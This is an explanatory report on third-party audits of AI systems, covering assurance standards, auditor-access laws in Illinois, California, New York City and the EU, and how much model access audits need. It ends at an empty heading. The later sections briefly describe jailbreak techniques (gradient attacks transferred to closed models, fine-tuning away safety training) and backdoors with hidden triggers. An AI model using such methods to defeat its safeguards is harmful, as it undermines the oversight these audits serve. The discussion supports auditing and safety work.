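# Third-party audits of AI systems: what regulators and accounting firms can verify with limited access

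## What a third-party audit of an AI system is

A third-party audit of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, by someone independent of that organisation. The auditor tests the system or organisation against stated criteria, such as a law, a technical standard or the organisation's own written policy, and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. Companies have long had their financial statements checked this way, and outsiders also scrutinise consumer products and food supply chains. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged outside scrutiny of AI to be less rigorous than in these fields.

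Legislators and companies have begun to ask for more third-party assessment of AI systems. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, describes the proposals then in circulation. They include audits of particular uses of AI, private bodies that would certify models, a government office that would approve systems before release, and outsiders stationed inside the companies. The group calls all of these "third-party AI assessment". An audit is one type of assessment, with parts that the broader term does not include.

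### The parts of an audit

Accountants have described these parts most fully. Their general rulebook for examining anything other than past financial figures is an international standard, ISAE 3000. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) issues a local edition, *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (New Zealand) 3000 (Revised)* (2014). Accountants reserve the word "audit" for financial statements and call everything else an "assurance engagement", but the same structure applies to any subject that can be measured against criteria. Such an engagement has at least three parties: the party responsible for the thing under examination, an independent practitioner who examines it, and the users of the report. According to the English accountants' institute ICAEW, the users are typically people who receive services, assets or information from the responsible party.

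For example, a software firm might sell a tool for sorting job applications and tell employers that the tool selects men and women at similar rates. The firm is the auditee, and that statement is its claim. The users are the employers who might buy the tool, and perhaps also job applicants and a regulator.

The auditor can't test whether the rates are "similar" until the term is defined with a number. Suppose the criterion is that, over a calendar year, the lower of the two selection rates must be at least 90% of the higher. According to the firm, the tool selected 1,000 of 4,000 men, or 25%, and 690 of 3,000 women, or 23%. The women's rate is 92% of the men's, so the claim holds on the firm's own figures. The auditor then checks these figures by recounting the decisions from the tool's logs, tracing a sample of applications from the employers' files into those logs, and questioning the staff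 who compiled the totals. Finally, the auditor signs a written report that sets out the criterion, the work and the conclusion.

The result of an audit depends heavily on the criterion chosen. Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the users must be able to see them. Different criteria can meet these requirements and still produce different results. XRB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the complaints it resolves and another by repeat purchases. Similarly, a hiring tool could pass a test of selection rates but fail a test of how often it rejects well-qualified women. An employer therefore learns very little from reading that a tool "passed an audit" if no criterion is named.

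### Verifying a claim and evaluating a system afresh

The recount in the hiring example is verification, which Brundage and colleagues define as checking whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, and they want audits of the largest AI developers to include both. An auditor evaluating the hiring tool might send it pairs of invented applications, identical except for the applicant's sex, and compare the scores. The auditor might also test for differences by age or race, which the firm had made no claim about.

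The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, makes a similar distinction in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), between what it calls confirmation and robustness. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own tests by running them again, reviewing whether they measure the right thing, or following the reasoning from results to a safety conclusion. Each method catches different faults. Repeating a test may reveal that the model's answers change with small changes of wording, or that the scoring has a hidden bias. Reviewing the design may reveal that a test meant to measure the ability to build a biological weapon measures only general knowledge of microbiology, but it will miss errors that appear only when someone runs the test. In robustness, outsiders choose their own methods and check whether the safety conclusion still holds.

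Verification addresses a definite question, but the company being audited chose that question, and its claim can be true yet concern something that matters little. Fresh evaluation avoids this problem, but the auditor usually needs more time and access, and the company can dispute an unwelcome result by challenging the method.

### Neighbouring kinds of assessment

Several other activities resemble a third-party audit, and people often give them the same name.

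An organisation's own staff carry out an internal audit, often with better access than outsiders get. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, write that organisations use internal audits to improve products before release and to check compliance with outside rules. They add that outsiders do not regard these audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. The hiring firm's compliance team could perform the recount described above and get the right answer, but an employer would still have to trust the firm's report of it.

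A red-team exercise is a structured attack in which testers try to bypass a system's safeguards with techniques a malicious user might use. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out, because other testers or more time might reveal it. The exercise need not have a pass mark, so it may not establish whether the system meets a standard, although an auditor may use the results as evidence.

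Certification is formal confirmation that a product or organisation meets a standard, usually based on some form of audit. Under the European Union's AI Act, independent "notified bodies" assess certain high-risk systems, including biometric ones, before they reach the market. Certifiers need a standard precise enough to assess compliance against. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2021) saw the lack of commonly accepted standards as a main barrier to checking AI systems for compliance, and doubted that the bodies then drafting standards were aiming for unambiguous, measurable ones.

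A regulator's investigation differs from an audit in its powers and purpose. An investigator may start from a complaint, can often compel a company to produce records, and works towards a decision on whether the company broke the law. The two can overlap, however. A summary of assessment types by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute defines "regulatory inspection" as a check of a system against the rules of the place where it operates, and lists both regulators and auditors as doing this work.

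Researchers and journalists also test products without the company's help. In the best-known case, the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending, and found racial bias against defendants of colour. Verma and colleagues call the study an audit. ProPublica was independent and had evidence, but work of this kind doesn't show the public the company's internal records and procedures. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and publicly available products. An outsider can rarely use these alone to establish the exact conditions of a company's test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

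An "agreed-upon procedures" engagement is easy to confuse with an audit because accountants perform both. The client and the accountant agree on a list of steps in advance, and the accountant reports the result of each step without giving an overall conclusion. For example, the accountant might report having "recalculated the selection rates and found them to agree with the firm's spreadsheet". That finding would not establish whether the spreadsheet was right.

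The term "AI audit" has no settled meaning. The accounting firm EY notes that people sometimes call AI assessments "AI audits" or "AI assurance", while *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for technical examinations of a system and uses "assurance" when the work also includes a review of the organisation's processes. Research also applies "audit" to work that would not meet a strict definition. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of studies that audit AI as part of a larger system, set three conditions for an audit: independent auditors, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and an evaluation of risks at the level of the whole system. In most of the studies, the auditors were neither external nor independent, and fewer than 5% of the studies cited an established standard or certification. More than 66% of the audits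 were concepts or proposals, so these figures reflect a young research literature more than the practice of working auditors.

### Levels of assurance and materiality

Accountants recognise two degrees of confidence in an auditor's conclusion, called reasonable assurance and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion. The model wording in ISAE 3000 is "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a greater risk of being wrong. The auditor then words the conclusion negatively, reporting that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material breach of the law.

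The auditor does quite different work to support each sentence, though the two sound alike to a lay reader. For limited assurance on the hiring tool, the auditor might ask the staff how they compile the figures, look for odd jumps in the monthly totals, and follow up anything suspicious. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also have to examine the firm's controls over the count, such as a rule that a second person checks every total, and do more than ask whether the firm had put them in place. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors work from samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a separate four-step scale for the largest AI developers, the AI Assurance Levels, on which the auditor takes less on trust at each step.

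Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who has agreed to give reasonable assurance but cannot get enough evidence for it is not allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason. The auditor must instead qualify the conclusion, decline to give one (a "disclaimer") or, where the law allows, withdraw.

At both levels, an error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the claim. Suppose the auditor's recount shows that the hiring firm recorded five rejected women as selected. Correcting this lowers the women's rate from 23% to about 22.8%, but the ratio is still above 91%, and no employer would decide differently. Sixty such mistakes would affect fewer than 1% of the 7,000 records, but correcting them would lower the rate to 21% and the ratio to 84%, so the claim would fail. Auditors also keep a running tally of errors that are immaterial on their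 own, because four unrelated errors, each miscounting five women, would together push the ratio below 90%.

Many claims about AI can't be assessed with this kind of arithmetic. If a company promised ten safety checks and carried out nine, the auditor must judge how much the missing one mattered, and two competent auditors could disagree. If an error is material, the auditor issues a qualified conclusion ("except for…") when its effects are confined, or an adverse one when they undermine the claim as a whole.

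### A single date or a period

An audit's conclusion also applies to a specific date or period. A familiar example is SOC 2, a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) for reporting on how service companies protect customer data. arc42's *SOC 2* points out that the result is a licensed accountant's report, not a certificate. *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, from the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, distinguishes two types of report by the time they cover. In a Type 1 report, the accountant attests that the company had suitable controls in place at a specific point in time. A Type 2 report covers a period, which KirkpatrickPrice puts at six months or more, and the accountant also attests that the controls worked.

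*Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement on cybersecurity in health benefit plans, lists the contents of the longer report: a description of the system, management's written assertion that the controls were well designed and effective "throughout the specified period", the accountant's opinion on those matters, and a description of the tests and their results. Only readers who understand the system and its risks may use the report, so the general public usually doesn't see it.

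Suppose the hiring firm has a rule that staff must test each new version of the tool for bias before release. An auditor who looks on 1 March can confirm that the rule exists and that the firm has the means to apply it. That finding would still be true of 1 March if everyone ignored the rule from 2 March onwards. To learn whether staff obeyed the rule, the auditor needs several months of release and test records. The period those records cover is separate from the audit window, which is the time during which the auditor has access. For example, an auditor may have two weeks to examine a year of records.

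Neither type establishes that controls will keep working after the period ends, and AI products change faster than most things accountants examine. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which a conclusion holds and withdraw it when those conditions no longer apply.

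### Who audits, and why they see only part

Four kinds of auditor do this work, and they differ in who pays them and how independent they are. Regulators examine companies under statutory powers. Public audit offices examine government bodies, often with a legal right to the records they need. Accounting firms work under contract and professional rules. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the AICPA, the US accounting institute, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a certification in October 2026 that covers business risk from AI systems and agents. Specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, mainly test the most capable models.

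An auditor without a legal right of access sees only what the company chooses to show. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information, such as protecting trade secrets and users' data. Some safety information is also dangerous to share, and developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. But companies also have an interest in a favourable report. Brundage and colleagues found that developers who give auditors access typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the audit's timing, scope and publication.

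The central problem of third-party auditing is how much an outsider can establish under such restrictions, because each one limits what the auditor can conclude. If the hiring firm provides only monthly totals, the auditor can check the rates calculated from them but not whether the totals are correct. With black-box access, the auditor can send applications to the tool and see the scores, which is enough to learn how the tool treats those applications today but not what happened to last year's 7,000 applicants. Logs for March support a conclusion only about March. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant must normally refuse the work if the client's terms seem certain to leave no basis for any conclusion. If the limits are less severe, the accountant may accept them and report a narrower conclusion, but an employer who reads only the word "audited" will not know how narrow it is.

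## Laws that give auditors and regulators a right to look

Legislators have begun to set rules for audits that AI companies could previously arrange on their own terms. In 2026 Illinois required the largest AI developers to undergo yearly audits, and California set rules for the people who sell audits. European Union law already required the biggest online platforms to give auditors access.

New York City's law on hiring tools requires an audit but does not entitle the auditor to see any particular record. Of the measures in the table below, only the Illinois and EU laws require a company to open its records to an outsider. The table leaves out the FRONTIER Act, which was still a bill before Congress in September 2026.

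| Measure | Who may look | At what | When | Confidentiality and readers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (binding) | An auditor hired by the developer | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | Developer may restrict notes and copies; state and public see a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 (voluntary for developers) | Auditors with a state designation | Whatever the developer agrees to show | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Auditor reports its methods to the state | Loss of designation |
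| California AB 1405 (binding on auditors) | Registered auditors | Whatever the auditee agrees to show | From 1 January 2029 | Auditee receives the report | Removal from the registry, referral to the attorney general |
| New York City Local Law 144 (binding on employers) | An independent auditor, with no right of access | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Within the year before use | Employer publishes a summary | Up to $500, then up to $1,500 per violation |
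| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 (binding) | An independent auditor hired by the platform | All relevant data and premises | At least yearly | Regulators see the full report, the public an edited one | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 74 (binding) | National regulators | Documents and data; source code as a last resort | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Regulators must protect trade secrets | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
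| EU AI Act, Article 92 (binding) | The EU's AI Office or experts it appoints | General-purpose models, including source code | Since 2 August 2026 | Regulators must protect trade secrets | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| US executive order, June 2026 (voluntary for developers) | Federal government and some infrastructure operators | Unreleased models | Up to 30 days before release | Framework unpublished as of September 2026 | None |
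| White House accord, September 2026 (voluntary) | An external auditor or evaluator | Whether the company's safety controls work | Signed 29 September 2026 | A committee of the company's board receives reports | None |

### Illinois: a yearly audit of the largest developers

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It builds on California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which requires large developers to publish and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risks. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what they claim. Illinois added a requirement for an outside audit, which California's law did not include.

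The duty falls on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An audit under the Act therefore won't establish whether a model treats job applicants fairly.

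From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first meets the definition if that is later, the developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with section 10 of the Act, which covers its safety framework, the reports it publishes with new models and its public statements about catastrophic risk. The compulsory audit does not cover section 15, which requires the developer to report a serious incident to the state within 72 hours, but an auditor would still check whether the developer followed any incident procedures in its own framework. Because the framework duty also starts on 1 January 2028, an auditor who begins work early that year will have only a short record to examine.

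The auditor largely checks the developer against a framework that the developer wrote. Section 10 lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased models, but largely leaves the developer to decide what to promise on each. If a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, then releases one without that test, the auditor can report a deviation. The same release might comply if the developer had promised only to "consider" testing.

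The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. In the example, the public might see a report with the weapons results blacked out, while the auditor reads them in full. But the access clause mentions only materials and does not expressly cover staff interviews or tests on the model. No provision settles who decides what is necessary if the auditor and developer disagree. The auditor's best argument for wider access probably rests on another clause, which requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards.

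The developer may also impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking, and forbid copying or removing anything. These restrictions could make it hard for an auditor to keep the usual record of the evidence behind each conclusion.

Under the Act's independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The Act doesn't limit how many years a firm may audit the same developer. It also doesn't expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped design, although professional standards might.

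In the report, the auditor describes whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10, explains any material deviations and recommends improvements where they apply. The auditor must also:

- assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including the authority it gives to the senior staff responsible for them;
- list the people who worked on the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest;
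- describe the methods and the kind of information reviewed.

The lead auditor signs to certify the results. "Substantially complied" resembles the accountants' phrase "in all material respects", but the Act does not specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance. Two auditors could therefore do quite different amounts of work and state their conclusions in the same words.

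The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and may still redact the report if they ask for access to it. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

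Journalists can't use a public-records request to see what was redacted from an audit report. The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted reports held by the state, along with any of the auditor's working papers and notes that the state receives. The exemption implies that officials may sometimes hold an unredacted report, but the audit provisions do not require the developer to give them one.

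A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply if the developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about that framework. Only the attorney general can sue. The Act has no separate penalty for withholding a document from the auditor, so the attorney general would probably have to argue that an audit without the document did not meet the law's requirements. For the smallest company the Act covers, with $500 million in annual revenue, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue.

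### California: rules for auditors

California's governor approved two more laws on 9 September 2026. Both regulate auditors, but neither requires AI companies to be audited or gives auditors a right to see their records.

Senate Bill 813 creates an official status, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for granting the status and procedures for withdrawing it. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and remain free of the assessed company's control. Auditors may accept payment from that company at market rates, but the terms must not depend on the result. Each designated organisation must report yearly to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on any changes to its governance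 or funding that bear on its independence, but it does not have to report what it found at any particular company.

Accounts of the law differ because legislators rewrote the bill before passing it. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes a new state commission that would publish two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for more advanced safety practice. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither the commission nor the standards. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records amendments as late as 26 August, four days before the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6.

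The final law expressly lets developers operate in California without hiring a verification organisation, but it gives them a modest legal reason to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a standard identified through the scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use the audit to help show that it took care, but would not gain immunity. Virginia legislators also took up the verification-organisation model in 2026, in House Bill 797.

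From 1 January 2029, Assembly Bill 1405 prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for an AI system to comply with state law. An audit that a software firm commissions only to reassure its customers might therefore fall outside the law.

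A registered auditor must give the auditee a report that sets out the scope, the results and the evidence for them. The report must also describe the audit's limitations, including "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available". This rule is valuable when access is restricted, because an auditor who asked for a year of logs and received one month would have to record the gap. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the auditee, and it doesn't require the auditee to publish it. A customer who hears that a product passed an audit may therefore never learn about the gap.

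The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, or assign anyone who held a position of responsibility in the audited area at the auditee during the previous 12 months. People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the auditee while it is under way. Earlier drafts collected in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) would also have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that ban.

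Auditors must keep their reports and supporting evidence for ten years. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the independence rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

### New York City's bias audits

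New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, is older and much narrower. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the previous year. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", which must at least test whether the tool affects people differently by sex, race or ethnicity.

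The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules interpret this narrowly, so a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equally weighted factors can conclude that the law doesn't apply and skip the audit.

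For tools that select candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often, as in the earlier hiring example. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 50% and still meet the audit requirement, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

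The auditor has no legal right to demand data from the employer or from the vendor that built the tool. The employer must publish a summary of the results before using the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### Private auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives private auditors much wider access than any of the US laws above. Article 37 applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the service complies with the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce risks from its recommendation algorithms.

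The company must give the auditor "access to all relevant data and premises" and answer spoken and written questions, and it must not obstruct or unduly influence the work. The Illinois law mentions only materials. The Commission added detail in a delegated regulation, a binding set of rules made under powers in the Act. It requires the auditor to work to a reasonable level of assurance and the company to describe its internal controls to the auditor before testing begins.

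Auditors must keep what they learn confidential. They must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it. No organisation may audit the same company under Article 37 for more than ten years in a row. Fees can't depend on the audit's result.

The auditor gives one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor could not examine something or reach a conclusion on it, they must explain why in the report. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the company has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify refusing them. The company must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but the Commission and the national regulator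 receive the complete report, whereas in Illinois the state is entitled only to a redacted one.

Breaches of the Act can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also investigate directly, so it does not have to rely on an audit report it doubts. For example, it can inspect a company's premises or order the company to explain its databases and algorithms.

### Regulators under the EU's AI Act

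The AI Act gives the strongest rights of access to public authorities. Article 74 entitles market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products on sale, to "full access" to the provider's documentation for high-risk AI systems, such as most hiring tools, and to the data used to train, validate and test them. The access is limited to what is relevant and necessary for the authority's task. Where appropriate, the authority can work remotely, through an interface that lets its software query the provider's.

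Access to source code is subject to stricter conditions. The authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the data and documents, or have found them insufficient. For example, a regulator examining a hiring tool would first read its documentation and test it on the provider's data. If the regulator could not explain from either how the tool handled incomplete applications, it would have grounds to ask for the code.

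These powers will matter little until the duties they enforce take effect. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

Article 92 covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and include those that frontier developers build. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, may evaluate such a model if it cannot tell from the provider's documents and answers whether the provider is complying with the Act, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk at EU level from one of the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code,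 through an interface or other technical means, but must state its reasons and set a deadline.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities that obtain information under either article must protect trade secrets, including source code. Article 92 gives no right of access to an auditor the developer hires privately, unless the Commission appoints that auditor as one of its experts.

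### US federal measures

The US federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary access. According to EY, it announced agreements on 5 May 2026 under which several leading developers would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation see models before release. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump delayed signing that version after objections from industry.

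The order directs federal agencies, but developers can decline to take part. In September 2026, a group of policy advocates asked the president to publish the framework that supports the order, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what criteria the government applies or whether a review ends in a written conclusion, so it is difficult to judge how thorough the reviews are. This pre-release access may be useful to the government, but the public can't rely on it as it might on an audit.

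The FRONTIER Act, House bill 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on 23 July, would make independent audits a national requirement. A discussion draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had already included a section on audits by independent verification organisations. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act's requirements would vary with the size of the developer, and its sponsors want uniform standards in place of differing state rules. OpenAI, one of the companies the bill would regulate, supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

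The FRONTIER Act creates no rights or duties unless Congress passes it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. If the FRONTIER Act becomes law and leaves state laws in force, it could also change how developers comply in Illinois. The Illinois Act lets a developer meet its state duties by following a federal law that the state has designated, provided that the federal audit and incident-reporting rules are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.

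Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia made a broader promise on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

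The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as a formal adoption of self-regulation, with only a vague reference to possible later laws. The accord also gives the companies wide discretion over the outside assessment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound, because one company could hire a large team with broad access and another a small team with a narrow brief, and both could claim to have kept the promise.

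Illinois law could make some of these promises enforceable. From 2028, a large developer's published framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer does not follow its framework. If a signatory included the accord's outside assessment in its framework, state law would then require it to have that assessment done.

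## How much access to the model an audit needs

The laws described above mostly don't specify how much access to an AI model an auditor may have. Researchers disagree about how much an audit needs. Some argue that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much, while others reply that outputs are what affect people. Experiments since 2025 suggest that the access needed depends on the claim being tested.

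### Degrees of access

A typical AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on examples. The model combines a user's input with these weights in a series of layers. Each layer produces intermediate numbers, called activations, and the last one produces the output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes which tests become possible as an auditor sees more of this process.

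An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, but can still run a standard set of test questions, write attacks by hand, or have a program try thousands of prompts and keep those that work. The auditor can also develop an attack on another model whose weights are public and then try it on the audited model.

The next degree of access adds output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every token that could come next. If a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, the auditor can't tell from the refusal alone whether it came close to complying. The probabilities let the auditor see which changes of wording make compliance more likely and pursue those. For a hiring tool, the equivalent is the raw score behind each "select" or "reject".

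An auditor who can read a model's activations can study what information the model is using. For example, sample conversations can reveal that a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users, but they can't rule it out. If no statistical test can distinguish the two kinds of user from the activations, the auditor has stronger evidence that the chatbot won't flatter either. An auditor who can also change the activations can look for internal states that lead to harmful outputs, which is sometimes easier than finding prompts that produce those outputs.

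With the weights, an auditor can calculate gradients, which measure how much a small change to the input would raise the chance of a particular output. The auditor can then choose changes that make a failure more likely, instead of trying them at random. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by applying gradient methods to open models and then transferring the attacks.

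Finally, the auditor may have the right to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Developers use safety training to stop models from giving dangerous help, but this may suppress an ability without removing it. Researchers have almost entirely undone such training by fine-tuning models on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who does the same learns what someone who stole the weights, or a customer with fine-tuning rights, could get from the model.

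The auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights for most of this work. Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, the auditor's code runs on the developer's computers and only the results leave them. They treat access to surrounding records, such as training data and internal test results, separately. An auditor may have extensive access to the model but none to these records, or the reverse.

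### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and give five reasons. A professional algorithm auditor responds to each reason in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024).

One argument against relying on black-box access is that a model has far too many possible inputs to test. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter and may miss rare failures, such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches the model to harmful behaviour. mathbabe replies that auditors can instead use all the historical data they can obtain to see how the system treated real people. This is a good answer for a hiring tool with a year of decisions behind it, but a model awaiting release has no such history, and logs won't reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered. The historical data also has to come from the organisation being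 audited, so this kind of audit combines black-box access to the model with considerable access to surrounding records.

Another objection to limited access is that an outsider can't examine the parts of a system separately. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because the model is safe, or because a separate filter blocks the answer. mathbabe argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that finding the faulty part is a job for whoever repairs it. This seems right for a claim about discrimination, since a rejected applicant is equally harmed whichever part was at fault. It is less convincing for a claim about dangerous abilities, because the filter offers no protection once someone has stolen the weights.

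Black-box tests can mislead. The result depends on which inputs the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The blog mathbabe takes the position that how a system reasons doesn't matter as long as it consistently passes a varied set of discrimination tests. This is reasonable if the tests resemble real use and the developer can't prepare for them.

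The remaining two objections from Casper and colleagues are that explanations based on outputs alone are often unreliable and that black-box findings give engineers little help in fixing a problem. The first matters where the law entitles people to an explanation of an automated decision. mathbabe accepts both points but says that explaining decisions and fixing problems are not an auditor's job. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to look for problems that are easy to fix.

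Much of this dispute is about what an audit is for. For mathbabe, an audit should determine whether a system is harming identifiable groups of people, which auditors can largely do from the system's outputs. Casper and colleagues are also concerned with severe failures that have not happened yet. Black-box queries can reveal such a failure but can't rule it out.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system and lets the auditor test cases that have not yet arisen. Black-box audits work whatever the system's internal design and are easy to repeat. Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs more access.

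### Trade secrets, leaks and cost

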